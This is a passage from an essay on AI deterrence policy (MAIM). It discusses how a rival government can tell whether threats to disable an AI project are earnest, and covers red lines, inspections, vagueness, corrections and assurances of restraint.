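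Suppose instead that a serving president's national security adviser hands the rival's ambassador a letter. According to the letter, the president will treat it as a grave threat if AI systems at a named laboratory begin designing their successors without human researchers approving each major step. She proposes that inspectors from both countries check the approval records every month. If they find that the laboratory has crossed the line, or if it shuts them out, her government will disable the project.

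The rival would learn much more from this letter, which tells it what to avoid, how to show that it is complying and what would follow if it didn't. The letter won't win applause from voters, and somebody has evidently thought about how the arrangement would work. If the rival's government was already inclined to take AI threats seriously, this is one of those it should take most seriously.

The letter shows that the president is addressing the rival, but her threat could still be a bluff. She wants the laboratory to slow down whether or not she would attack it, and a private letter is easy to write. She may also care more about the inspections than about the threshold, since inspectors could bring home a competitor's secrets.

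A rival can test a threat by asking awkward questions about it. Would the threat still apply if people approved each step but spent only a minute on it, or if the laboratory moved the work to another site? Would the president accept the same inspections of her own country's laboratories, and what would she do for a rival that complied? A government that has worked out a real policy should be able to answer, and its defence and foreign ministries should give similar answers. Confused answers suggest that the government hasn't decided what it is threatening to do, though good answers don't prove that it would attack.

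Answering these questions takes time, which could be a serious problem. The two governments can exchange many letters if an intelligence recursion lasts a year, but if it lasts a few weeks, as some of MAIM's critics fear, the rival may have to decide whether a threat is earnest after only one. Governments that want to be understood would do better to discuss their red lines before either is close to crossing one.

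### Making an earnest threat easier to recognise

A government that means its threat wants its rival to know. Private channels are the obvious place to start, because the rival can ask what the words mean. Katagiri and Min's study of the Berlin crisis offers some support for using them.

However, bluffing is less risky in private, because nobody at home will find out if the leader backs down. Private messages can also miss people who need to hear them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and recall a warning from nuclear history that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". That person might run an AI company and cross a secret red line without knowing it exists.

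A government could also write detailed internal rules and publish only a short statement. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 paper by security specialists (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the United States adopt a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials and a concise public position that is deliberately less specific. The proposal is meant to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI, so applying it to threats against a rival's project extends the idea.

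Agreeing on enforcement rules in advance would have addressed McNamara's worry in 1962 that Kennedy might draw a red line before deciding how to enforce it. Officials with agreed rules are more likely to give consistent answers, and a leader who knows the rules has less need to improvise.

But the rival can't read the classified part, and a government with no plan could publish the same three sentences as one with a careful plan. A government could reduce this problem by privately showing its rival the part of the rules that defines the threshold, while keeping its methods secret. Gekker and colleagues also see a tension between making commitments believable and staying free to respond sensibly to unexpected cases. They warn that publicly naming AI assets as strategic might draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are.

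Hendrycks and Khoja defend some deliberate vagueness in public threats. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive is sufficient, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This suggests that vague threats can deter, but rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A national blackout is also easy to recognise, whereas two governments could argue for months about whether a laboratory had automated its research.

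Vagueness about the response seems less harmful than vagueness about the threshold. A rival that doesn't know whether to expect sanctions or sabotage still knows what to avoid. If it doesn't know what is forbidden, it may cross the line by accident or assume that no line exists. A vague threshold also encourages the small steps that worried Abecassis, because the government making the threat can't easily say which step crossed it. Governments may still keep the threshold vague, because it is embarrassing to move a public line drawn in the wrong place.

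Governments could also correct stray remarks quickly. If a president says at a rally that she will "switch off" a rival's AI, and her staff explain the same day that she was talking about export controls, the rival has one fewer threat to interpret. If governments reliably correct such remarks, the threats they don't correct should become more believable. Truman's White House did something similar in 1950, with partial success. There is little direct evidence that a habit of correction would make later threats clearer, and the claim is an inference from such cases.

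The rival may take a correction as a retreat, or as permission to go ahead. A clarification can also become policy, as Perry's statement on Libya showed. Once a government is known for correcting mistakes, every remark it leaves uncorrected will look deliberate. Staff would struggle to keep up with a leader who talks about AI every day, particularly if she resents the corrections.

The rival also needs to believe it will be safe if it complies. A country that gives up a powerful AI project may fear that the other side will finish its own and use it against the country that stopped. An assurance that restraint will be rewarded, or at least not exploited, makes the rival more willing to comply. It may also help the rival judge whether the threat is earnest, because a government that has worked out what to offer in return probably wants compliance as well as approval from its allies and public.

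Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. A government can't make that promise unconditionally while threatening to attack projects above some threshold, but it could promise to leave the rival's projects alone below it, which is closer to what MAIM requires. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

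Patell and Guest explain why it is so hard to believe American assurances that the United States wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy its rivals, and much of their reasoning applies here. A country that is honest about its intentions today may change its mind once AI has made it far stronger, or once it has a different leader. Private assurances aren't credible because a country can easily give them without meaning them. Public ones may not be much more credible, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

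The proposed methods are modest or untried. Regular diplomacy gives a rival noisy evidence about what a government wants, and repeating an assurance shows that the government hasn't openly changed its mind. More ambitiously, a government could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. Diplomacy offers little precedent for this, and perhaps no sum would be large enough to deter a government that could gain dominance over every other country.

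Patell and Guest point out, however, that a moderately believable promise might be enough, because a rival will usually be unsure whether AI can bring such dominance at all. The government making the threat could probably be most convincing by accepting the same limits and inspections on its own AI projects. It would then have to slow down too, and a government that only wanted to hold back a competitor would be reluctant to do that.
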